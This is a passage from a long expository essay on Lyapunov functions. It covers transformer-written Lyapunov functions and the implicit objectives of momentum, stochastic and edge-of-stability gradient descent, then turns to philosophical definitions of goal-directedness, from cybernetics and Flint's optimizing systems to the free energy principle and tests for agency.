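Here h is the size of the gaps between the data points, λ controls how much the method smooths the data, and r lies between 1/2 and 1. For m evenly spread data points, ‖w‖ is proportional to 1/√m. The quantity A depends on the points used in the kernel step, which one can choose as densely as needed. More smoothing reduces the second term, which comes from the noise, but increases the last term, which comes from the smoothing itself.

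With the best possible λ and r = 1, the terms that depend on the data shrink like m^(−1/6) in up to three dimensions, so halving them takes 64 times as much data. In ten dimensions they shrink like m^(−1/20), and halving them takes about a million times as much. These figures describe the guarantee, and the actual error may be much smaller. The theorem also requires f to have at least 9 continuous derivatives in two dimensions and 21 in ten. As before, Giesl and colleagues exclude a neighbourhood of the equilibrium, but this neighbourhood can shrink as the data become denser.

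### Formulas written by a transformer

A trained network V may be accurate but hard to check by hand. In *Global Lyapunov functions* (2024), Alfarano, Charton and Hayat instead train transformers, the type of network behind language models, to read a system of equations and write a formula for V. Training requires many systems with known Lyapunov functions. These are scarce, but one can produce more by choosing V first and then constructing a system for which it is a Lyapunov function.

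For example, choose V = x² + y⁴, whose gradient is (2x, 4y³). Start with steepest descent, then add a sideways motion along the contours of V, here x times the gradient turned by a right angle. This gives

x′ = −2x + 4xy³,  y′ = −2x² − 4y³.

The sideways terms cancel in the orbital derivative of V, leaving −4x² − 16y⁶, so the origin attracts every state. Whoever built the two equations already knows V, which anyone else would have to find. A transformer can train on many such pairs of systems and Lyapunov functions.

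The network may learn to undo this construction and do worse on systems that arise in other ways. Tests on independently generated systems are therefore more informative than tests on new pairs from the same generator. *Global Lyapunov functions* compares the transformers with a sum-of-squares solver modelled on SOSTOOLS. The solver returns a Lyapunov function, reports that its template contains none, or fails to reach an answer. The paper concludes that the transformers outperform existing solvers on polynomial systems and find functions for some non-polynomial systems, which sum-of-squares methods do not handle directly.

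A separate program can test the transformer's output by checking whether V and −V′ are sums of squares, which is much easier than finding V. The proof then does not depend on how the transformer found V. The transformer can be useful even if most of its outputs are wrong, as long as the program rejects the wrong ones.

### Which function the search returns

The choices built into a successful search determine which of the many valid functions it returns. In the counterexample loop above, any c greater than 4 would have ended the search. The learner happened to try c = 4.5, which ranks the state (3, 0) above (0, 1), but c = 20 would have reversed the order.

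The other methods involve similar choices. In his two-variable example, Parrilo allowed V to have degree 4 and set the solver to keep the higher-degree terms small, which is why the answer was quadratic. He notes that any other solution would have proved stability equally well. One alternative within degree 4 is V + V². In the kernel method, the user chooses the rate p, which determines V up to an added constant. In the graph method, Goullet and colleagues weight each attractor by its distance from its repeller, so that false attractors created by the grid have little influence.

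The function V may also have helped shape the system. When a learner trains a control rule and V together, as in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, it adjusts the rule to make V decrease, so a different V could have led to a different rule. After training, the controller computes its actions from the state alone, so deleting V would not change its behaviour.

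## What training algorithms with a known objective decrease (1964–2026)

The function that a search returns depends partly on the search method, so it need not be what the system's designer wanted to minimize. Algorithms that train neural networks allow a test, because their designers choose the objective. This objective is a loss f, a function of the network's weights x that is large when the network's outputs are wrong. (Here f no longer denotes the right-hand side of the equation.) If someone who does not know f watches the weights change and finds a function that decreases along their path, we can check whether that function is f.

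The objective f is one function that decreases along gradient flow, x′ = −∇f(x), and it falls at the rate |∇f|². Practical algorithms add momentum, estimate the gradient from random samples and take steps of finite length. Each of these modifications changes which functions decrease.

### Momentum

Boris Polyak proposed adding momentum to gradient descent in a 1964 paper on speeding up iterative methods. In continuous time, his method becomes

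x″ + cx′ + ∇f(x) = 0,

which describes a ball with friction c rolling over a landscape of height f. The ball's state includes its velocity v = x′ as well as its position. As with the pendulum, friction drains its energy. E = f(x) + ½|v|² changes at the rate −c|v|², so it never rises, but f can. Take f = x²/2 and c = 0.4, and release the ball at x = 1. By the time it passes the minimum, after 1.8 units of time, f has dropped from 0.5 to 0. The ball then overshoots to x = −0.53, where f is back up to 0.14. Meanwhile the energy falls from 0.5 to 0.24 and then to 0.14.

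No nonconstant function of position alone can replace E. The ball can pass through any position with velocity v or −v, and a function of position that falls in one case rises in the other. The observer must therefore look for a function of position and velocity. If they find E, setting v = 0 recovers f.

They may find a different function, though. For the loss f = ½x₁² + 2x₂² with c = 1, Lyapunov's matrix equation with Q = I gives a strict Lyapunov function that equals 1.5x₁² + 2.625x₂² when the ball is at rest. At (1.5, 0), the loss is 1.125 and the Lyapunov function is 3.375. At (0, 1), the loss is 2 and the Lyapunov function is 2.625, so the two functions rank these points in opposite orders.

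### Nesterov's method

In 1983, Yurii Nesterov proposed a momentum method for convex losses, whose graphs lie on or above all their tangent planes. After k steps, it guarantees a loss within a constant times 1/k² of the minimum, while gradient descent guarantees only 1/k. Su, Boyd and Candès (2015), in *A Differential Equation for Modeling Nesterov's Accelerated Gradient Method*, showed that for small steps the method follows

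X″ + (3/t)X′ + ∇f(X) = 0.

This is the rolling ball again, with friction that fades over time. The energy f + ½|X′|² still never rises, but that does not show how fast f approaches its minimum. For this purpose, Su and colleagues use

𝓔(t) = t²(f(X) − f*) + 2|X + tX′/2 − x*|²,

where x* is a minimizer and f* is the least value of f. Substituting the equation for X″ gives

𝓔′ = 2t[f(X) − f* − ∇f(X)·(X − x*)],

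which is at most zero because f is convex. Since 𝓔 starts at 2|x₀ − x*|² and its second term is never negative, f(X) − f* is at most 2|x₀ − x*|²/t². The loss itself goes up and down on the way. For f = 0.02x₁² + 0.005x₂², the trajectory from (1, 1) repeatedly overshoots the minimum, and each overshoot produces a bump in f.

𝓔 depends on time and contains x*, the very point that the algorithm is looking for, so nobody can evaluate it before solving the problem. It is a tool for proving a rate. Even for gradient flow, where f falls, Su and colleagues get the corresponding rate from another function, t(f − f*) + ½|X − x*|². Still, 𝓔 is not far from the energy. Dividing it by t² gives

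f(X) − f* + ½|X′ + 2(X − x*)/t|²,

and the extra term 2(X − x*)/t fades as t grows.

### A potential defined by the steady state

Stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient at each step from a small random batch of examples. In the earlier example of noisy descent on x²/2, the loss fell on average except near its minimum, but the noise had only one direction to act in. Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, studied noise that is stronger in some directions than in others. Their continuous-time model is

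dx = −∇f(x) dt + √(2T·D(x)) dW.

Here W is Brownian motion, D is the covariance matrix of the gradients of single examples, and T is the learning rate (the step size) divided by twice the batch size. They assume that the weights have a unique steady-state distribution ρ, and define a potential

Φ(x) = −T ln ρ(x).

Φ is low where the algorithm spends most of its time. They split the motion −∇f into three parts: −D∇Φ, a correction for noise that varies with the weights, and a remainder j, which they assume has zero divergence. Their main theorem is that the average of Φ, minus T times the entropy of the distribution of the weights, falls until the distribution reaches the steady state. They conclude that stochastic gradient descent minimizes Φ on average while favoring higher entropy, and that Φ equals f only if the noise is equally strong in all directions.

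The falling quantity equals T times the relative entropy with respect to ρ, plus a constant. As the section on Markov chains showed, relative entropy falls for every ergodic chain, whatever its purpose. The theorem therefore adds little to the definition of Φ, and the important question is how much Φ differs from f.

A quadratic loss shows how large the difference can be. If f = ½xᵀHx and D is constant, then Φ = ½xᵀUx, where U⁻¹ solves Lyapunov's matrix equation in the form HU⁻¹ + U⁻¹H = 2D. Let H = diag(1, 3), and let the noise act only along the diagonal, with D = [[1, 1], [1, 1]]. Then

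f = ½x₁² + 1.5x₂²,  Φ = 2x₁² − 6x₁x₂ + 6x₂².

| State | f | Φ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 2 |
| (1, 0.5) | 0.875 | 0.5 |

The weights are more likely to be near (1, 0.5), although the loss is higher there. The remainder is j = (−3x₁ + 6x₂, −2x₁ + 3x₂), which circulates the weights along the contours of Φ. The steady state is therefore not reversible, although 0 is still the most likely location.

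Uneven noise does not always cause circulation. With D = diag(1, 3), Φ is ½(x₁² + x₂²), which still differs from f, but j is zero. This contradicts Chaudhari and Soatto's remark that j is nonzero whenever the noise is uneven. For a quadratic loss and constant noise, circulation requires the noise and the curvature to have different main directions.

Chaudhari and Soatto measured the noise in small image classifiers with roughly 20,000 weights and found it extremely uneven. The rank of its covariance matrix was only 0.3% to 2% of its dimension. They also trained a smaller network for 100,000 passes through its data and found slow periodic components in the weights' motion, which they interpreted as loops. Slow drift could also produce such components, and the gradient was still shrinking, by about a factor of 3 over the run. In their most striking example, the algorithm circles a saddle point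 of the potential, but they chose the drift directly and made the noise even. By their lemma, such a drift cannot be the gradient of any loss, so the example does not show that training behaves this way.

Later work supports the general point. *Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics* (2021) also finds that the steady state is generally not reversible and differs from the distribution that f alone would give. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes circulating currents that persist after the training loss has levelled off. Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2023), in *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, studied losses that stay the same when some weights are scaled up and others down. The noise then biases training toward solutions where the noise is balanced between the two groups of weights,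 a bias that is absent from f. *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) writes the effective loss in a two-valley model as the original loss plus a correction due to the noise.

*Probing Implicit Bias in Semi-gradient Q-learning* (2024) constructs an effective loss for a reinforcement learning method that has no original loss and whose updates need not follow the gradient of any function. The existence of an effective loss Φ is therefore no evidence that an algorithm has an objective.

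### Steps of finite length

Without noise, gradient descent with learning rate η moves from x to x − η∇f(x). Gradient flow turns continuously along the way, so after a time η it arrives somewhere slightly different. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, asked which flow passes closer to the steps. To second order in η, gradient flow moves by −η∇f + ½η²H∇f, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. Adding −½ηH∇f to its velocity cancels the unwanted term. Since H∇f is half the gradient of |∇f|², the corrected flow is the gradient flow of a modified loss,

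f + (η/4)|∇f|².

For f = kx²/2, the table shows the factor by which one step, or a time η of each flow, multiplies x.

| ηk | Gradient descent | Flow of f | Flow of modified loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.900 | 0.905 | 0.900 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.607 | 0.535 |
| 2.1 | −1.100 | 0.122 | 0.014 |

For small steps, gradient descent decreases both f and the modified loss, so the decrease cannot show which of them is the objective. The exact path does not show this either, because it is exactly a sequence of steps on f and approximately a flow on the modified loss. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) tests a method for recovering the extra term in the modified loss from observed updates. The method has to compare each update with gradient flow on f, because the update equals −η∇f and comparing it with that would leave no difference to measure. *On the Implicit Bias of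 Adam* (2023) carries out the corresponding analysis for Adam, a widely used algorithm that adapts its step sizes.

### The edge of stability

In the last row of the table, gradient descent diverges while both flows converge. This happens whenever the curvature k exceeds 2/η. In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and others found that neural networks typically train at this threshold, even without noise. The sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of H, rises until it reaches 2/η and then hovers there. The weights bounce between the walls of a valley, and the loss oscillates but falls over longer periods.

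Even in one dimension, f can then stop being a Lyapunov function. *The Map Behind the Flow* (2026) gives exact formulas for f = x⁴/4 − x²/2, which has a minimum of −0.25 at x = 1, with curvature 2. With η = 1.2, the curvature exceeds the threshold of 1.67, so gradient descent that starts near the minimum moves away from it. It settles into a cycle between x = 0.731 and x = 1.140, where f alternates between −0.196 and −0.228. A complete Lyapunov function for this rule has a local maximum at x = 1, where f has its minimum, and is lower on the cycle. With η = 0.1, f falls at every step near x = 1.

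Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, derives an exact condition for the loss to fall. A step d changes it by

−(|d|²/2η)(2 − ηr),

where r is a weighted average of the curvature along the step. The loss falls exactly when r is below 2/η. In the cycle above, r is 1.28 on the way down and 2.05 on the way up, which average to 1.67. More generally, if the loss stays bounded and the sum of |d|² grows without limit, the average of r, weighted by |d|², must tend to 2/η. If the steps die out, as when gradient descent converges to a minimum, the theorem does not force the curvature towards the threshold.

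A loss from Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, shows how training can stay at the threshold without diverging:

f(x, y) = ½(y + x)x² − ε(x + y), with ε = 0.01 and η = 0.3.

The line x = 0 is the floor of a valley. Along it, f = −εy falls as y increases, but the valley also gets steeper, because the curvature across it is y. Once y passes 2/η = 6.67, x starts to oscillate. Each step changes y by −η(½x² − ε), so large oscillations push y back below the threshold, where the oscillations shrink. On average, y stays constant when the mean of x² is 2ε. The mean loss is then roughly ½ · 6.67 · 0.02 − 0.01 · 6.67 = 0, higher than the −0.067 just before the oscillations began.

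### Central flows

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, follow the average position of the weights instead of each bounce. Suppose that the weights oscillate around this average with mean square σ² in the sharpest direction. To leading order, the average gradient is then ∇f + ½σ²∇S, where S is the sharpness, so the average follows

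x′ = −η(∇f + ½σ²∇S).

The central flow sets σ² so that the sharpness S stays at 2/η as long as gradient flow would push it higher. This removes from ∇f the part that would raise the sharpness. The negative of what remains is either a descent direction or zero, so f never rises along the central flow. The mean loss of the actual weights is higher than f on the central flow by σ²/η. In Berthier's example, this accounts for the difference between −0.067 and 0.

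Cohen and colleagues trained a Vision Transformer, a network for classifying images, with η = 0.01. After its sharpness reached 200, at about 2,900 steps, the weights stayed close to the central flow but moved far from the path of gradient flow. The central flow also predicted the size of the oscillations, even with three sharp directions at once, and was similarly accurate for other architectures. It was less accurate for large learning rates and after large spikes in the loss. The experiments used the whole data set at every step, so whether a similar flow exists for random batches remains open.

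The limit on sharpness is an assumption based on observation. Berthier derives the central flow as the limit of gradient descent in ever steeper valleys, but his calculation is not a rigorous proof. He also has to assume the limit on sharpness, and notes that artificial examples can violate it. *Edge Flow* (2026) models the strength of the oscillations with a separate equation, and reproduces the overshoot in sharpness that the central flow averages out.

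Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, derive both the central flow and a finer model from a function that Litman introduced for pairs of successive weights:

A(x, y) = f(x) + f(y) − |x − y|²/(2η).

The critical points of A are the fixed points and two-step cycles of gradient descent. In their finer model, the midpoint of the pair descends A while the distance between the two points ascends it, so A generates the motion but is not a Lyapunov function. They also derive new central flows for Polyak's method and Adam, and these flows track the training of real networks.

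### Getting the loss back

In several of these cases, one can recover f by combining the decreasing function with enough knowledge of the algorithm. For the rolling ball, this requires knowing that v is a velocity and that the function found is the energy. For the quadratic loss with noise, Φ and D together determine H through the matrix equation, and H determines f.

Changing the algorithm's settings can also help distinguish its objective from the effects of those settings. Someone who watched gradient descent on Berthier's loss only at η = 0.3 could mistake y = 6.67 for the goal. At η = 0.15 the threshold is 13.3, so y can increase well past 6.67. The stopping point therefore depends on the step size, while f decreases all along the valley.

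## Whether convergence is enough for a goal (1943–2026)

A neural network's loss is an objective because somebody chose it. A marble in a bowl comes to rest at the bottom from every side, and by the converse theorems some function decreases along the way until it does, though nobody chose that function. Whether this gives the marble a goal depends on the definition of a goal, and several influential definitions require little more than convergence.

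### Purpose as a final state

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow wanted to make purpose a respectable scientific concept again. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, their essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. They call behaviour purposeful if one can interpret it as directed to a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation to something else. Purposeful behaviour is also teleological if it uses negative feedback, meaning that the remaining error corrects the movement along the way. A target-seeking torpedo meets both conditions, but a clock is not purposeful because its movement has no final condition.

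The definition covers only active behaviour, in which the object itself supplies the energy. This excludes the marble, whose energy comes from whoever lifted it. The exclusion does not depend on the motion, since a motorized cart programmed to follow the marble's equation would count as active despite having the same trajectories and Lyapunov functions.

Feedback does not guarantee convergence. If each correction overshoots, the next one has to be larger, and the machine swings further and further past its goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare this to a patient with a damaged cerebellum, whose hand swings more and more widely as he tries to bring a glass of water to his mouth. The patient clearly has a goal, so a system can have a goal without converging to it.

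The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby dropped the restriction to active behaviour. His *Design for a Brain* (1952) says that one may describe the behaviour of any stable system as "goal-seeking", because the system returns to its resting state after each displacement. The first example is a pendulum, followed by a thermostat and a searchlight that tracks aircraft by radar. If "returns" means asymptotic stability, then by the converse theorems Ashby's goal-seeking systems are exactly those with a strict Lyapunov function.

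Ashby went further in *Principles of the self-organizing system* (1962). He argues, in a passage quoted in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Self-Organization*, that systems in general go to equilibrium and that most states are not equilibria. A system going to equilibrium therefore leaves some states and stays in others, which he calls selection in a "purely objective sense". The first premise is too strong, since a frictionless pendulum never settles. For systems that do settle, the argument shows only that they end up in fewer states than they could have started in.

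### Flint's optimizing systems

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimizing system more carefully, as one that tends to move from any state in a broad basin to a much smaller set of target states, even if something disturbs it on the way. Flint looks at the whole system, without dividing it into a part that optimizes and a part that it acts on. One example is a team of builders sealed in with food, materials and a blueprint. If someone removes a wall at night, the builders replace it the next day. A tree is also an optimizing system, although no single part of it does the optimizing. A satellite is not, because after a push it stays in its new orbit.

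Flint notes that the definition is very close to that of a dynamical system with attractors. A review published with the essay objects that the clause about disturbances is redundant, because a system that is still in its basin after a disturbance will converge. This is right for a single push but not for disturbances that never stop. The discontinuous rule described earlier, for example, can fail to converge if small errors keep recurring.

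Flint's first example is a program that finds √2 by gradient descent on (x² − 2)², with step size 0.001. If someone overwrites the current estimate while the program runs, it will recover. Estimates between 0 and about 15.9 lead to √2, but −1 leads to −√2, and from 30 the steps overshoot by more each time and the estimates diverge. Flint's claim that the starting estimate can be any number is therefore not quite true, and finding the basin takes some work even for a one-line optimizer.

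### The triviality argument

Flint explicitly counts a ball rolling into a valley as an optimizing system. The converse theorems seem to support this verdict by the following argument:

1. Every asymptotically stable system has a strict Lyapunov function.
2. A system with a strict Lyapunov function minimizes that function.
3. A system that minimizes a function has that function as its objective.
4. A marble in a bowl is asymptotically stable.
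5. Therefore, the marble has an objective.

If the argument is sound, having an objective is trivial, and saying that a chess program has one would not distinguish it from the marble.

Premise 1 is a theorem under the continuity conditions given earlier. It does not cover the frictionless pendulum, or the point on the circle whose equilibrium is attracting but unstable. It does cover marbles, cooling cups of tea and many other things that people do not normally think of as having objectives.

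Premise 2 is true by definition if "minimizes" means that the function falls until it reaches its least value. If it means steepest descent, the premise is true away from the equilibrium under a suitable metric. But "minimizes" may also mean that the system would find another way down if something blocked the first. No converse theorem implies that, because each theorem is about one fixed equation, and an obstacle changes the equation. For example, the marble stops if it hits a wall placed across the bowl.

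Lyapunov functions are not unique, which is a problem for premise 3. If one of them is the marble's objective, so are all the others, and they agree only on how to rank pairs of states where the motion leads from one to the other. From these shared rankings we learn only that the marble goes to the bottom, which we already knew. Any single function also ranks other pairs, but those rankings come from whoever chose the function. An objective in the ordinary sense should settle such comparisons, for instance whether a chess player prefers a certain draw to a risky attack.

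Height also helps predict what the marble will do in other bowls, which most Lyapunov functions for the first bowl do not. This is a reason to prefer height, but it comes from the physics of gravity, not from the converse theorem. Even then, height supports only a modest objective. The marble can get stuck in a dent halfway down, which is consistent with "it rolls downhill" but not with "it seeks the lowest point".

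### The same argument for utility functions

Rohin Shah made a parallel argument in a 2018 essay, *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. Some theorems in decision theory show that an agent with consistent preferences acts as if it maximizes the expected value of a utility function. Shah argues that this does not mean a sufficiently rational machine must pursue goals, because any behavior, even that of a robot that only twitches, maximizes some utility function over complete histories of the world. One such function assigns 1 to histories in which the agent does what it in fact does, and 0 to all others.

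This is the same construction as the cost (u + kx)² in the section on optimal rules, which made every control rule optimal. It applies even more widely than the Lyapunov argument, because the robot need not converge to anything. In both cases, the theorem guarantees that a function exists, but the system seems to have a goal because we also assume that the function is simple, concerns only outcomes, or stays the same when circumstances change. Those assumptions may well be true of a particular machine, but they need separate evidence.

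### Bottle caps, breadth and robustness

Eliezer Yudkowsky had defined optimization by its results, counting a process as an optimizer if it produces something that ranks high in an agent's preferences and would be unlikely to arise by itself. Daniel Filan objected that some definitions of this kind make a bottle cap an optimizer, because it keeps water molecules in a tiny part of the space they could otherwise occupy.

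Flint gives two reasons why the bottle cap does not meet the new definition. The target set, in which all the water is in the bottle, is no smaller than the basin, and nothing brings back a molecule that gets out. As Flint says, the second reason restates the first, since a tendency to return would make the basin larger than the target.

The marble's basin is larger than its target, so Flint's reply does not exclude it. Instead, Flint treats optimization as a matter of degree. A ball in a valley recovers if someone changes its position or velocity, but not if someone builds a barrier. A robot that keeps the ball at the bottom can lift it over the barrier, so the combined system is more robust. It is also more fragile in other ways, since changing a single bit in the robot's memory may disable it. Another small change may make the robot carry the ball to the top instead, whereas a microscopic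 change to a valley generally won't make a ball roll somewhere else. Flint calls a system retargetable if a small change can redirect it this way, and suggests that this property may be close to what people mean by an agent.

Grading systems this way avoids a sharp line, but it requires a measure of how broad a basin is, and the dynamics do not determine one. A smooth change of coordinates can turn the basin of any asymptotically stable equilibrium into a ball, so its breadth depends on the choice of distance between states.

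A more serious problem is that Flint requires the system to be physically closed and its state to include every atom. In classical mechanics, the flow of a closed system preserves volume in the space of positions and velocities, so a target set must have at least as much volume as any set of states that flows into it. When the ball comes to rest, its energy warms the valley, and there are far more states with the ball at the bottom and a slightly warmer valley than states with the ball on the slope. Flint argues similarly that the universe as a whole is at most an extremely weak optimizing system, since nearly all its possible states are already close to maximum entropy. But the same reasoning applies to the ball and the builders. Their targets are small only if we choose, reasonably, to count a few variables, such as the ball's position, and ignore the heat.

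### The equilibrium problem in philosophy

Philosophers had already spent decades trying to define goal-directedness in a way that excludes cases like the marble. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, calls this the equilibrium problem. Ernest Nagel, following Gerd Sommerhoff, identified goal-directed systems by their plasticity, meaning that they can reach the goal from different starting points and by different routes, and their persistence, meaning that they compensate for disturbances. The standard example is the water content of mammals' blood, which the kidneys and muscles keep at about 90%. Nagel admitted that almost every return to equilibrium has both features, and that a concept that covered them all would be superfluous.

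Nagel therefore added that the variables governing the system must be independent of one another. Bedau examines several versions of this condition and finds a counterexample to each:

- If the system needs two independent variables, a pendulum on a rubber band qualifies, because the temperature changes its length.
- If it needs two independent restoring forces, a steel pendulum above a magnet qualifies.
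- If those forces must also be coordinated, the condition excludes the kidneys and muscles, which respond separately to the concentration of water.
- If the balance of forces must depend on how the system is built, the marble qualifies again, because shattering the bowl destroys the balance.

Requiring a complicated causal connection does not help. Bedau imagines a chain of pendulums whose rubber band lengthens with the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. This chain is no more goal-directed than a simple pendulum.

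Bedau concludes that the marble has no goal because its motion has no value. If an animal had a marble in a bowl as its organ of balance, the marble would move exactly as before, but its motion would now benefit the animal, and the organ would be part of a goal-directed system. The example convincingly shows that the dynamics do not determine whether something has a function, but it is less clear that every goal has to be good for someone. A computer worm that kept spreading after its author's death might benefit nobody, but it would be odd to say that this changed what the worm was doing.

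Some philosophers are willing to accept the wider concept. Tugby, in *Teleology*, suggests that thermostats are arguably goal-directed, and that even the water cycle might be. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, disagrees and lists three things that no definition based on behaviour has managed to do: exclude the marble, pick out a single goal, and allow for goals that nobody reaches, as when a salmon returns to a stream that has dried up. A Lyapunov function does none of these, because it exists for the marble, is not unique, and always has its minimum at a state the system approaches.

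The third failure has prompted attempts to describe error in dynamical terms. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama treat goals as attractors that form and dissolve as an organism acts, and failure as a lack of coordination between its goals and its habits of movement. Their main case is an infant who has repeatedly found a toy in one place, sees someone hide it in another, and still reaches for the first. On this account, the infant's mistake is a conflict among its own tendencies. A marble can't have such a conflict because it has only one tendency.

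### The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle is the most ambitious attempt to find something like cognition in stable systems. It starts with a noisy system that has a steady-state distribution ρ. The surprisal of a state x is −ln ρ(x). Up to a constant factor, this is the potential Φ that Chaudhari and Soatto defined for neural network training. The claim that the system tends to minimize surprisal is nearly a tautology, because surprisal is by definition low where the system spends most of its time.

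The principle's distinctive claim is that the system appears to infer what lies outside it. The principle divides the variables into internal states, external states and a "Markov blanket" between them, such that the internal and external states are statistically independent given the blanket's state. For each state of the blanket, the average internal state then corresponds to a probability distribution over external states. According to the principle, the internal states move as if they were improving this distribution, by reducing a quantity called free energy that is never less than the surprisal.

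Three beads in a warm liquid satisfy the statistical part of this description. Springs join the left bead to the middle one and the middle one to the right one, and another spring ties the middle bead to a fixed point. With positions μ, b and η, and with equally strong random kicks to each bead, the average motion is

μ′ = b − μ,  b′ = (μ − b) + (η − b) − b,  η′ = b − η.

In the steady state, if the middle bead is at b, both outer beads are at b on average and vary independently around it. The left bead's average position is therefore also the best estimate of the right bead's position. One can describe the left bead as encoding a belief about the right bead, which it never touches, but the same description would fit many other objects joined by springs.

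In 2021, Martin Biehl, Felix Pollock and Ryota Kanai gave counterexamples to a central lemma in an early version of the theory and showed that different papers defined Markov blankets in non-equivalent ways. They also argued that where the lemma does hold, the encoded distribution must already equal the true conditional distribution, and that the interpretation as inference therefore lacks sufficient support. In their reply, Friston, Lancelot Da Costa and Thomas Parr discussed how circulating flows couple parts of a system, and distinguished exact from approximate inference.

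In 2022, Miguel Aguilera and colleagues tested the principle on simple linear systems. The required conditions held only for a narrow range of parameters, and excluded the asymmetry between perception and action that is typical of living things. Aguilera's group also found that the argument wrongly equates the average rate of change of the internal states with the rate of change of their average. In the bead example, whenever the middle bead is at 1, the left bead is also at 1 on average, so the left bead's average velocity is zero. But the middle bead is moving back at an average rate of 1, so the best estimate is changing at that rate too, and the left bead does not keep up with the estimate it supposedly encodes.

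Friston and colleagues later reformulated the principle in terms of whole paths, and claimed only that certain kinds of system can be interpreted as performing inference. Friston has also compared the principle to the principle of least action, which physicists apply to a system rather than test as a hypothesis about it. This defence makes the principle harder to refute but also less informative about goals. *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* notes that classical mechanics itself can be formulated in teleological language, yet few people conclude that planets have goals because they obey the principle of least action.

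### When a goal predicts better than a mechanism

Even if a goal description always exists, it may not be useful. Daniel Dennett treats something as having beliefs and goals when doing so predicts its behaviour better than the alternatives. One could describe a lectern as wanting to stay where it is, but this would predict nothing we did not already expect. According to Okasha, Dennett sees no sharp line between real and "as if" goals and asks only when the description helps.

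The marble fails this test, because its equation of motion is short and predicts its whole path. A thermostat is a borderline case. "It wants the room at 20 degrees" is useful to someone who has never opened it, but "it turns the heater on below 20 degrees" is just as short and also lets us predict what will happen when the heater breaks. The goal description helps a great deal with a chess program, because someone who cannot calculate its next move can still predict that it will take an undefended queen and that it will probably win.

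Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg turned this idea into a calculation in 2018. They compare two families of hypotheses about an object's movements. A "device" follows a direct rule from inputs to outputs, and an "agent" does whatever best serves some goal. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the object is an agent. Suppose an object keeps moving towards a lamp. In an empty room, "move towards the lamp" and "get to the lamp" predict the same path. If the object takes the shortest way round walls in one room after another, the device's rule has to get longer and longer to predict its path, while the agent's goal stays the same.

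The result depends on what counts as a device. A program that plans a route to the lamp is also a rule from inputs to outputs. If the device family includes such programs with little extra penalty, the agent hypothesis loses most of its advantage, much as Armstrong and Mindermann found when they tried to use simplicity to separate a person's preferences from their planning. The calculation therefore measures how useful goals are to an observer with a particular set of mechanical explanations. The answer doesn't depend on the object alone, which is close to Dennett's own view.

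### When behaviour would change with its consequences

In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Zachary Kenton and colleagues instead proposed defining an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions affected the world in a different way. Testing for this requires experiments, or a causal model that predicts their results, because observing the system in a single environment is not enough.

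Okasha describes similar tests for animals that the psychologist Anthony Dickinson had suggested. A rat that keeps pressing a lever for food after the experimenter has made the food unattractive is acting out of habit. A goal-directed rat should stop, and it should also learn a different action if the food begins to depend on that action instead. Okasha considers the second test too strict for animals in general, since an animal could act on a desire without being able to learn which action causes which result.

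The marble fails again. If someone cuts a hole in the bottom of the bowl, it rolls in the same direction as before and falls out. The thermostat fails too if we consider only the finished device. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will switch it on when the room is cold and leave it running as the room gets colder. An engineer designing a thermostat for a cooler would connect it the other way round, so the engineer and thermostat together would pass. A chess program that searches through possible moves will play differently if someone changes the rules it searches with, but one that has only memorized good moves will not unless its developers retrain it. Whether such a system passes depends on whether we count its design or training process as part of it.

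This dependence seems acceptable, since each answer is correct about a different system, but one has to say which changes the system could respond to, and when. It also makes Flint's retargetability more exact. In a related result from 2025, Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals, without failing too often, must have learned a model of its environment, and that one can recover this model from the agent's behaviour. A thermostat with a dial accepts many targets, but it needs only one rule, with a different number for each target.

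Changing the consequences can also show which goal a system has. Okasha discusses Larry Wright's example of plankton that change their depth during the day. In nature, light varies together with other things that matter to the plankton, so their movements alone do not show what they are following. Experiments with artificial light show that they are following the light. The behaviour probably benefits the plankton by helping them avoid predators, which is its evolutionary function but not its goal in Wright's sense.

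### How far a utility function predicts choices

Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed a numerical measure in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). Given a utility function, it measures how much better than random guessing one can predict a system's choices by assuming that the system tends to choose options with higher utility. The model allows for mistakes, using the same kind of randomness as the inverse reinforcement learning methods described earlier. If a system has two options and takes the better one 90% of the time, the score is about 0.53 bits per decision. The score would be 1 bit if the system always took the better option and 0 if it chose at random.

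The following scores assume that the system always chooses one of the best options, and that the utility does not distinguish between them.

| System and assumed utility | Options | Best options | Bits per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat, room near 20 degrees | 2 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Chess program, winning the game | 30 | 10 | 1.58 |
| Marble on a slope, getting lower | 2 | 1 | 1.00 |

The marble gets a score only if we assume that it chooses between left and right, because the measure applies only to decisions. We therefore cannot use the measure to determine whether the marble is an agent. We first have to decide which events are choices, and Kenton and colleagues' criterion is one possible basis for doing so.

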